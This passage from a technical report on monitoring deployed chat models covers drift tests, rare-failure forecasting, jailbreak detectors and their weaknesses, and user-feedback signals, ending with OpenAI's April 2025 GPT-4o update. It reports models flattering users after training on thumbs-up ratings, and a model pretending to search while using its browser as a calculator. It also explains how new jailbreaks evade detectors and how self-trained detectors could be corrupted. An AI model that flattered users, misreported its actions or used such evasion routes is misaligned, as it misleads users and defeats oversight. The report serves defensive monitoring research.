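Chat services have the opposite difficulty, since their samples can be so large that almost any difference is statistically significant. With 1,000 held-out requests, guessing exceeds 52.6% accuracy only one time in 20. With a million, that limit falls to 50.08%. Suppose the share of requests for recipes rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. A classifier that labels every recipe request as new and everything else as old would be right 50.1% of the time. That would be significant in the larger sample, but few developers would want an alert for such a small change.

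A doubling of misuse from 1 to 2 in 10,000 requests would raise the classifier's accuracy to only 50.005%, even if it recognised every harmful request. The test would need around 270 million held-out requests for this difference to be statistically significant, so it would detect the change in recipe requests long before the rise in misuse. Developers should therefore look at the size of a difference and the requests that cause it, and count known kinds of harm separately.

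MAUVE, a similarity score for two sets of texts, measures the size of a shift directly. It turns each text into an embedding, as Clio does, and sorts the embeddings into groups. This gives two histograms, P for the old texts and Q for the new. MAUVE then forms mixtures R = λP + (1 − λ)Q for values of λ between 0 and 1, and measures how far P and Q each lie from R using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For each λ it plots the point

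(exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R)))

where c is a fixed scaling constant. The score is the area under the resulting curve. It is close to 1 when the histograms match and close to 0 when they barely overlap.

Seegmiller and Preum computed MAUVE on samples of 1,000 old and 1,000 new prompts and compared the results with a random baseline, which is necessary because two random samples from the same traffic also differ slightly. MAUVE separated real shifts from the baseline better than the other measures they tried, averaging 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between places. But it describes the traffic as a whole, so a few hundred people with a new jailbreak would barely affect it.

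Tests that compare two fixed periods can also be slow to pick up a small change that persists. A cumulative-sum alarm keeps a running total of the daily excess:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is today's count, μ is the usual count and k is an allowance, normally half the rise that the developer wants to detect. On ordinary days, the allowance brings the total back towards zero. If the count rises and stays high, the total climbs, and the alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit h.

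Suppose the invented service's daily alerts have a standard deviation of 950, and a doubling of misuse would add about 950 alerts a day. The developer sets k at 475. With h at 3,800, the alarm would take about eight days to detect the doubling and would go off falsely about once every 11 months. Raising h to 4,750 would reduce false alarms to about one every two and a half years, but the doubling would then go undetected for an average of ten days.

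These figures hold only if days are independent, and the weekly cycle in Anthropic's data shows that they aren't. Comparing each day with the same weekday removes part of the problem. The usual level can also drift. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of it. An alarm based on raw alerts would also go off on the first day if the FPR doubled, but would take more than a week to detect a doubling of misuse. It would be better to base the alarm on the number of true alerts, estimated from reviewed samples.

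### What unlabelled requests cannot reveal

None of these label-free tests can show that p(y | x), the chance that a given kind of request is harmful, has changed, because they use only the requests. If the distribution of requests, p(x), stays the same, a test will raise an alarm exactly as often as it would if nothing had changed. More data or a better algorithm would not help.

The new usage policy in the earlier table of job-offer translations is such a case. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirms the point with an experiment that changed only the relation between inputs and outcomes. All of its label-free measures stayed at exactly zero.

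When p(x) changes as well, a test can detect that something has changed but not what the change means, just as a count of topics could not distinguish extra recruiters from extra scammers. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) describes the same problem in a model that uses customers' ages and page visits to predict whether they will leave. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises many existing tests for the false alarms this causes when a shift does the model no harm.

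Some methods estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels, but *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) stresses that this is impossible without further assumptions about how the data changed. The developer of a chat service would have to assume something like "new users who ask for translations are as honest as the old ones", which is what the developer wants to find out.

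Label-free tests are still useful for deciding which requests people should label first. But they can't detect a change in p(y | x) alone, so the developer also needs to label a small random sample on a fixed schedule. After each policy change, reviewers can relabel a stored set of old requests, as analysts can when topic categories change. Relabelling doesn't help detect scammers whose messages match those of honest recruiters, because the evidence is in the scammers' accounts.

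### Forecasting failures too rare to have appeared

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how common a failure is, but on a large service even a very low rate produces failures. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the average number of harmful answers is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare failures from tests in which none occurred.

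A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that it refuses in one test may still have a small chance of producing the unwanted answer. This chance, called the request's elicitation probability, gives more information than a pass or fail, because some refused requests are much more likely than others to produce that answer.

The forecast concerns the riskiest requests. A request with elicitation probability p gets a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ is roughly aψ + b. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the elicitation probability of the riskiest of n requests, they set log(1/n) = aψ + b, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability.

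Suppose that the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the line holds, it will shrink by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60, even though a test of 1,000 requests would probably have shown nothing wrong.

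Jones and colleagues tested the method on versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5, using machine-written requests for dangerous information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

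The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. Many of these probabilities were so small that even a large relative error made little practical difference. Most of the tests measured the chance of one fixed wording or keyword, because that is quick to compute, but a real user could get the same information in many other words. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method predicted whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time, and it was right in 75% of cases.

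*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of a harmful answer without such hand-made stand-ins, and finds that harmless rewording can change that chance by orders of magnitude. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains models so that their worst cases are easier to forecast.

The forecast by Jones and colleagues accounts for a larger number of requests, but it assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as those in the test and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Both assumptions fail when a new group of users arrives or people share a better jailbreak on a forum. The forecast is also based on only ten scores, and Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, whereas a chat service may receive billions of requests.

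Williams and colleagues forecast more common failures by replaying old conversations. They take real ChatGPT conversations, remove everything after a randomly chosen user message, and have an unreleased model write the next answer. An automatic grader then checks the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates it finds are the forecasts for the new model.

Over three releases, the forecasts tracked the later rates closely (a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When a rate changed by at least half, the forecast direction was right 84% of the time. But for GPT‑5.4, many rates changed little, and in the planned statistical test the method did no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast was for how often a model used its browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual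 rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between their test software and the live service.

Replaying old conversations can't reveal failures that those conversations don't provoke. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million; the chance of seeing it is about 10%. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as Pinterest does with posts. Jones and colleagues propose repeating their forecast on live traffic after release, so that the developer can see the highest elicitation probability rise before a harmful answer appears. Using new requests would also make the forecast depend less on earlier users.

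## Experiments with changed users and new attacks

Several things usually change at once on a live service, so a developer can rarely tell which change made the answers or the detectors worse. An experiment can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. The published experiments use small open models and public data, so their exact figures won't apply to a commercial chat service, but they show which safeguards fail and often why.

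### Learning from some users and serving others

Seegmiller and Preum tested how well a model trained on one group of users' conversations serves another group. They took 479,000 English conversations from WildChat and kept only the opening prompt and the reply from OpenAI's model. They fine-tuned three small open models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, to imitate the replies. Each training set had at most 10,000 examples.

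They divided the conversations by time, user group and place. For time, they split the conversations by date into 12 equal parts, which they call months. For user groups, they sorted internet addresses by when each first appeared and how many prompts it sent per day, which gave eight usable groups. For place, they used nine cities and regions, including Tokyo, Paris and California. Pairing each training set with later months, other groups or other places produced 192 settings. Fine-tuning each of the three models separately on each of the 27 training sets produced 81 models.

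In each setting, the tested model was compared with one other model, called the oracle. The oracle was the same base model, fine-tuned in the same way on an equal number of prompts, but its prompts included some from the same month as the test questions, or came from the same group or place. Both models answered 100 test questions, and GPT‑4o chose the better answer or declared a tie.

| What changed | Settings | Tested model lost | Tested model won | Tie | Similarity of old and new prompts (MAUVE) |
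|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later month | 64 | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
| Different user group | 56 | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Different place | 72 | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |

The loss rate, which is how often the judge prefers the oracle's answer, averages 73% over all settings. It does not measure the drop in accuracy or the share of wrong answers. If both models answered every question well but the judge always slightly preferred the oracle's answer, the loss rate would be 100%. Two equally good models would each lose about 41% of the time with the share of ties in the first row, so the 44% loss rate for later months is only slightly worse than parity.

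The oracle was also easier to beat in the tests over time, because its training prompts came from every month up to and including the test month. When the test questions came from month 7 and the tested model had learned from months 0 to 3, about half of the oracle's prompts came from those early months and only an eighth from month 7. Even then, one of the models lost 53% of comparisons and won 30%. In the tests across groups and places, all of the oracle's prompts came from the group or place that supplied the questions. The 44% and the 87% therefore measure different advantages, and they don't show that a new group of users does twice as much damage as the passing of time.

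The oracle won about 98% of comparisons across user groups, leaving out ties, although by MAUVE those groups were slightly more alike than the earlier and later months. Prompts from Tokyo and California were about as similar as those from different months, yet the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California's. Something other than the measured shift must be contributing to these losses.

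Better training answers in some groups can't explain the oracle's advantage, because every group was used on both sides of the comparison and the oracle nearly always won. Repeated prompts might explain it. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but they noticed that heavy users sent many variations of the same template. An oracle trained on someone's template would do well when another variation appeared in the test. That is a real advantage on a service with regular users, but it is weak evidence of how models handle unfamiliar tasks. Comparing two models trained on random samples of the same traffic would have been a useful check. The researchers computed such a baseline for MAUVE, which was 0.96, but their table of loss rates doesn't include one.

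The experiment is good evidence that recent prompts from the right users improve a small model that has had little other fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about a leading chat model, which learns from far more varied examples. But a developer could repeat the experiment on its own traffic by fine-tuning a copy of the current model on recent prompts and counting how often a judge prefers the copy. A rising count would suggest that retraining is worthwhile, and separate counts for each user group would show which group the current model serves worst.

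### How a jailbreak detector ages

Jailbreaks also change, and Piet and colleagues measured how this affects a detector. Their JailbreaksOverTime dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts are real prompts from WildChat, but the jailbreak traffic is partly simulated because companies don't release theirs.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are copies of 76 that appeared on the JailbreakChat website. The researchers drew ten for each day. Half the draws simulated novices, who were more likely to pick jailbreaks with more net votes, and half simulated experienced users, who favoured those gaining votes fastest. The other 900 came from JailbreakHub, and the team relabelled them by hand because many of the collected prompts were role-play scenarios that couldn't be reused for other requests. Nearly all the jailbreaks lacked a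 harmful question, so the team added one to each.

The team fine-tuned the detector, a small language model, on the first month of labelled data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

People could label each week's prompts to retrain the detector, but this is expensive, so Piet and colleagues tried self-training. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the team trained a new detector on all the data collected so far, treating those labels as correct. They used no human labels from after the first month. Over the whole period, this detector had a TPR of 99.7% at an FPR of 0.1%, the same as with weekly retraining on human labels. The detector that the team never retrained had a TPR of 95.8%.

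Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week, most new ones resembled those the detector had already been trained on, so it labelled them correctly, and training on them prepared it for the next week's. The simulation probably made this easier by drawing repeatedly on the same 76 jailbreaks. It also left out the days before each jailbreak's net votes peaked, so the data lack the early period when only a few people use a new jailbreak.

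With only one week of human labels at the start, self-training did much worse.

| Human labels at the start | Later retraining | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.3% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| One month | Weekly, detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | None | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| One week | Weekly, detector's own labels | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| One week | Monthly, detector's own labels | 96.7% | 95.6% |
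| One week | Weekly, human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |

After the one-week start, the self-trained detector could not reach an FPR of 0.1%. Piet and colleagues explain that a week of data represented later prompts too poorly, so the detector mislabelled more of them. When the detector misses a jailbreak, that prompt enters the training data labelled as harmless, which makes the next detector more likely to miss similar ones. Human labels correct these mistakes, so the detector in the last row recovers fully from the same poor start. Retraining less often makes the problem worse because the prompts have had more time to change since the detector was trained.

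The team ran each of these variations only once. Its main experiment, which it ran ten times, had a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for the detector without retraining. The difference between 97.5% and 98.0% may therefore be chance, but the gap between 97.3% and 99.8% is more convincing.

Retraining only on the prompts that the detector is least certain about might save money, but it can remove the benefit of retraining. When the team kept the most uncertain half, the TPR at an FPR of 1% fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, about the same as with no retraining. A detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is uncertain about, so selecting them concentrates its mistakes in the training data. Sending those prompts to human reviewers would make more sense.

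The experiment covers only single messages, and the simulated attackers know nothing about the detector. A real attacker who learned that a detector trains on its own labels might try to corrupt them, for example by changing the traffic in steps too small for the detector to flag. Any developer that uses self-training therefore needs people to label a random sample of messages, to check whether what the detector classifies as a jailbreak is drifting.

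### Testing what a suspected jailbreak does

Self-training relies on new jailbreaks resembling old ones. Piet and colleagues built a second system, active monitoring, for jailbreaks that don't. It detects them by their effect on a model rather than their wording.

The monitor first checks whether an answer was harmful and ignores the conversation if it wasn't. A language model then separates the reusable part of the user's message from the harmful question. The monitor combines the reusable part with ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small language model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a universal jailbreak. If the small model refuses the new questions or keeps answering the original one, the message probably contained no reusable jailbreak.

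At an FPR of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. It caught only 81.5% of all attempts because it is not designed to detect failed ones. The self-trained detector did better on these familiar attacks, with a TPR of 99.8% at the same FPR.

The order reversed when the team tried jailbreaks from two kinds of automated search that were not in the data. Among the attempts that produced harmful answers, active monitoring caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the self-trained detector caught 10% and 14%. The detector had learned to recognise the wording of jailbreaks that people wrote and shared in 2023, and the machine-made ones were worded differently. Active monitoring tested whether a jailbreak made a model answer questions that it would normally refuse, which the machine-made ones also did.

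The monitor still missed many of these attacks, mostly because it couldn't separate the reusable part from the question when some of the text was nonsense. It also depends on another detector to flag harmful answers, and it would miss a jailbreak that fails on the small test model but works on the developer's own model. Testing each suspicious message ten more times takes too much computation to do for all traffic. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using the monitor to find new jailbreaks for analysts, who can add them to the ordinary detector's training data.

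The two systems make partly different mistakes. Of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed, 57% had produced a harmful answer, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those. Using both systems raised the TPR from 99.8% to 99.9% and the FPR from 1% to 1.1%. On a busy service, even that small increase in the FPR would create many extra false alarms, so an analyst should confirm active monitoring's findings before anyone acts on them.

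### Thresholds that fail on real users' prompts

These comparisons report the TPR at a fixed FPR. But a developer can fix the FPR only on its calibration sample. *Beyond AUROC* tests whether the FPR stays the same on real users' prompts.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested five jailbreak detectors on four small open chat models. Four of the detectors monitor the model's internal computation as it processes a prompt, while the fifth, a simpler method, flags improbable sequences of words. The tests covered twelve families of published jailbreaks. For harmless prompts, they compared Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, with real users' prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat.

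The researchers first set each threshold so that 5% of 200 Dolly prompts would exceed it. MTK, the main detector they studied, kept a false positive rate (FPR) near 5% on other Dolly prompts. On ToxicChat, its FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. Other detectors had the same problem. On WildChat, the FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model.

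Some deviation from 5% is expected with only 200 prompts, but the team calculated that chance alone would rarely push the FPR above about 9%, and most combinations exceeded that. A ToxicChat sample of the same size gave a more accurate threshold for MTK than the Dolly sample did, which suggests that the type of prompt mattered more than the number. MTK gave the tidy Dolly instructions lower scores than real users' messages, so a threshold that only 5% of the Dolly prompts exceeded was too low for real traffic.

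Setting the threshold on real users' prompts reduces false alarms but also lowers the TPR, because much of MTK's earlier success came from flagging too many prompts of every kind. On one chat model, Llama 2, MTK with the Dolly threshold caught 96.5% of jailbreaks, averaged across jailbreak families, and flagged 23.6% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts. With a threshold from ToxicChat, it flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts but caught only 57.0% of the jailbreaks.

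Even 5% is far more than a large service could review. At an FPR of 1%, the internal detectors' average TPR over the twelve families ranged from 0.8% to 41.6%, depending on the detector and the chat model. The simplest internal detector, a linear classifier trained on Llama 3's internal activity, achieved the best result.

These low rates are hard to predict from AUROC, the measure researchers usually report. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. MTK had a high AUROC (0.918) for one jailbreak family on Llama 3, but at the 5% threshold it caught only 0.2% of that family.

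Both figures can be correct. If every jailbreak in a family scores higher than 93% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 7%, the AUROC is 0.93. A threshold that flags the top 5% of harmless prompts then catches none of the jailbreaks, while one that flags the top 8% catches them all. Much the same happened with this family on Llama 2, where the TPR rose from 11.4% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A small change in harmless traffic, followed by a routine adjustment of the threshold, could therefore remove nearly all protection against one family while barely changing the average.

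### What happens when a developer adds examples

Tehabsim and colleagues tested the effect of giving a detector examples of a jailbreak family it often misses. The detector, MTK, scores a prompt by comparing it with 800 harmful and 800 harmless reference examples. They replaced 200 of the harmful examples with ones from that family and, as a control, replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. They reset the threshold after each replacement.

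| Chat model | Target family caught, control | Target family caught, its examples added | Other 11 families caught, control | Other 11 families caught, target's examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new examples worked perfectly for the target family but lowered performance elsewhere by 6 to 7 percentage points. On Mistral, they failed even for the target family and removed most of the protection against the others. Only Llama 2 improved without losing performance elsewhere. The reference examples affect the score of every prompt, including harmless ones, so a change that helps with one family can also shift the other families' scores and the threshold.

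The choice of reference examples mattered a great deal even without a deliberate change. When the team kept the test prompts fixed and drew different reference examples, MTK detected anywhere from none to all of the target family on Mistral. The settings released with MTK ranked first or second by average AUROC among about 50 random draws on each chat model. The team doesn't speculate about how MTK's developers chose those settings, but a buyer would probably get worse results than the published scores.

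The results apply to detectors for older, small chat models, and the researchers had to adapt two of the detectors for some of these models. The attackers used published jailbreaks and didn't try to evade the detectors, so a determined attacker might do better. But catching a jailbreak prompt doesn't necessarily prevent harm. When the researchers manually checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, they found only three that gave practical help.

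### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Piet and colleagues report a true positive rate of 99.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Tehabsim and colleagues tested something different and found a true positive rate of at most 41.6%, even though they allowed a higher false positive rate of 1%.

| | Piet and colleagues | Tehabsim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector examines | The text of the prompt | The chat model's internal computation |
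| Harmful examples it learned from | Jailbreaks, with new ones added every week | Plain harmful requests |
| Test jailbreaks | Written by people, and often copies of ones in the training data | Twelve families, several of them produced by software |
| How the average is taken | Each jailbreak counts equally | Each family counts equally |

The training examples are probably the main reason for the difference in scores. The high-scoring detector was trained on many copies of the jailbreaks in its test. The internal detectors were trained on harmful requests but no examples of the jailbreak families, so they could detect each family only by its resemblance to an undisguised request.

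Results in both studies support this explanation. The 99.7% detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful jailbreaks from automated searches that were new to it. MTK did fairly well on jailbreaks that people had shared online, the family most like the JailbreaksOverTime data. At an FPR of about 5%, it caught between 72.5% and 96.3% of them, although the test included only 80. The difference in averaging widens the gap further, because a common and easy jailbreak can dominate an average over prompts but counts as only one of twelve families in an average over families.

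Neither figure describes how well detectors work in general. A developer that updates its detector often might come close to the higher figure for jailbreaks already circulating, but should expect much lower rates for new families of jailbreaks. It should therefore report the TPR separately for familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks, at a threshold that it has checked on recent harmless traffic.

### Alarms and automatic updates

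If thresholds and training data go out of date, a monitor needs a way to notice. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, watches the detector's scores, which arrive without any labelling. The system compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = maxₓ |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

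Here F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.3. An alarm goes off when D exceeds a limit that Leong set by running the system on 50 streams in which nothing had changed.

The test covered four detectors and five types of shift in 800 runs. In 86.8% of them, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 messages, the average delay was about 40 messages. This is fast, but each change was drastic, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. If misuse doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000 messages, 98% of windows of 100 would still contain no harmful message. The alarm is therefore better suited to a sudden, large increase in attacks than to the slow changes in JailbreaksOverTime.

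False alarms were 5.4 times as frequent when Leong ran the system, without recalibrating it, on varied traffic like a real service's. Setting a detector's threshold on Dolly prompts is the same mistake, and the remedy for both is to calibrate on traffic that resembles what the service receives.

Leong also tried to make the detector adapt after an alarm, using conformal prediction. This method uses labelled calibration examples to decide whether "safe", "unsafe" or both are plausible for a new message, and it refers the message for review unless exactly one label fits. When traffic changes, the system is supposed to give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. It trains a classifier to tell old messages from new ones and, with equal numbers of each, weights example x by

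w(x) = P(new | x) / P(old | x)

This step failed for three of the four detectors. Their embeddings contain so many numbers that the classifier could separate old from new perfectly. Every calibration example is old, so P(new | x) was close to zero for all of them. The software replaces very small weights with a fixed minimum, so all the examples ended up with the same weight and the adjustment did nothing, with no error message. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers helped two detectors, raising the share of cases in which the correct label was among the plausible ones by 33 and 20.5 percentage points. Leong checked this on only one type of shift.

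*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes an alarm that monitors only suspected attacks. It tracks how they appear in a model's internal activity and signals when the mix has changed enough to justify closer review or recalibration. It doesn't classify individual prompts, so it would run alongside an ordinary jailbreak detector.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) use unusual messages to update the detector directly. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company that uses a language model to answer customers. In a preliminary test, Meta's Llama Guard blocked 72% of plainly worded unsafe requests, but only 12% to 50% after the researchers disguised them in three ways.

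AdaptiveGuard is a much smaller detector that also measures how far each message lies from known safe and unsafe examples. If a message is far from both, the system treats it as a possible new attack and updates a small set of additional weights. In the test, it flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unusual, and 96.8% of the messages it flagged were jailbreaks. With one jailbreak per update, it typically needed two updates to reach its best detection rate for a new type of attack, compared with four for Llama Guard. Its F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, stayed at about 85% on ordinary prompts.

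The test was easier than real traffic would be. Yang and colleagues made all the attacks by applying ten known techniques to requests from one dataset, and more than half of the test messages were attacks. The published rates imply that the system marked about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts as unusual. On a service with 10 million mostly harmless conversations a day, that rate would produce around 350,000 false alarms.

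A larger concern is that the team updated the detector only with attacks that it had correctly recognised, so no harmless messages entered the training data by mistake. On a real service, a message may be unusual because its author is new, writes in another language or has found a new use for the model. An automatic update that treated such messages as attacks would train the detector to block the new users it should learn to recognise. Somebody has to review the unusual messages first, which makes the process slower than the figure of two updates suggests.

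### Whether a flag comes in time

A detector with a high TPR can still be of little use if it flags a conversation after the harm is done. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore scores monitors on when they first flag a conversation. Its test includes 582 artificial conversations in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests to an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email.

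Each conversation has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the user's overall goal. In one example, at message 25 the agent commits to sending a deceptive email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 is too early, one at message 25 is in time, and one at message 71 is too late.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
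|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation so far, judging the combined requests | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation so far, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that another step has extracted | 93% | 50% |

These four monitors all used Gemma 4 and flagged no more than 10% of harmless conversations. The monitor that caught the most harmful conversations had the worst timing. Judging the agent's latest action instead of the combined requests barely reduced detection and more than doubled the share of timely flags.

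Most of the badly timed flags were early, and an early flag can still prevent the harm. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 20 of the conversations already contained something harmful. Counting flags up to four messages before the window as timely raised the timely share by 14 to 27 percentage points. But the more a monitor relies on early hints, the more likely it is to interrupt someone whose requests only look like preparation for harm. A developer might therefore respond to an early flag by watching more closely, and block only once the agent starts to act.

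The exact percentages are uncertain. One model wrote the agents' messages and simulated the tools, and another marked where harm began. When two models independently marked the same 40 conversations, they chose exactly the same message in only 67.5% of them. The researchers also picked the best threshold for each figure after seeing the results. Choosing it in advance lowered the share of timely flags by about 12 percentage points on average.

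The benchmark also assumes that a flag stops the conversation at once. On a real service, a reviewer may have to read the conversation first, so the block can come too late even if the flag was raised within the harm window.

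## User satisfaction as a signal

To learn whether ordinary users are getting good answers, which even a perfect jailbreak detector would not show, developers collect users' opinions of the answers and watch what users do next. But users who give feedback differ from those who don't, and people sometimes like answers that are bad for them. These are also problems for training on the feedback, which developers are tempted to do because it is plentiful and cheap to collect.

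### What developers can measure

Explicit feedback includes thumbs up or down, choices between two answers and written complaints. Implicit feedback includes asking for another answer, rephrasing, leaving and coming back the next day. Before OpenAI releases an update to everyone, it tests it on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs up or down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

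| Signal | What it may show | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether the user liked the answer | A change in who bothers to rate, or flattery |
| Choice between two answers | Which answer the user prefers at first sight | Length or tone, when the user can't see the errors |
| Request for another answer | The first answer failed | The user wants several versions of a poem |
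| Rephrasing or correction | The model misunderstood | The user was vague or had a new idea |
| Written complaint | A serious problem, often with details | A banned scammer can complain too |
| Return visits | The model is useful | Habit, dependence or an employer's instructions |

The choice to rate is the largest source of bias. Let s be the share of conversations that satisfy the user. Suppose that satisfied users rate a fraction a of their conversations and dissatisfied users a fraction b. The share of thumbs up among all ratings is then

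s · a / (s · a + (1 − s) · b)

Suppose 80% of conversations satisfy the user, and users rate 1% of the satisfying conversations and 4% of the rest. Then 10,000 conversations produce 80 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down, which suggests a satisfaction rate of only 50%. If dissatisfied users then become half as likely to rate, perhaps because they leave instead, the share of thumbs up rises to 67% even though satisfaction hasn't changed.

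In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or take over personal decisions became more common in the sample, especially from around June 2025. The team could not tell whether they also became more common among all conversations. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people give ratings to complain about them, so other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the sample.

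Implicit feedback doesn't depend on anyone pressing a button, but it is hard to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the user messages after the opening request in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback. This doesn't necessarily mean that most users were unhappy, because the definition of negative feedback includes rephrasing a request and asking for missing details, such as a label on a chart's axis. Feedback was also more frequent later in conversations, so a count of it could rise simply because conversations got longer.

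Automatic labelling adds its own errors. When Liu and colleagues had GPT‑4o‑mini look for feedback in these conversations, it found 36% of the feedback, and only 61% of the messages it picked out contained any. Human readers did much better, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 for agreement on whether a message contained feedback, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Praise is also hard to use. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the requests that led to praise were jailbreak attempts, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were on average the best written, perhaps because users were thanking the model for good answers to difficult questions. Training on praise could therefore improve a model if the data came from WildChat but weaken its refusals if the data came from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

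### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT‑4o update, which made the model flatter users, is the best-documented case of a developer trusting user feedback too much. The company published two accounts of it within days.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases where the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

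An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while predicted user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. If its weight falls to 60%, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so the training starts to favour flattery. The two answers score equally when the main signal has two thirds of the weight, and a small change near that point can reverse the preference.

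OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the problem. Its offline tests, which run a model on stored questions, generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

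The user trial was a weak check because it used the same kind of evidence as the training. If training teaches a model to earn thumbs up, more thumbs up in a trial show that the training worked, but not that the answers improved. The testers' impressions were vague but came from a separate source.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and then began the rollback.

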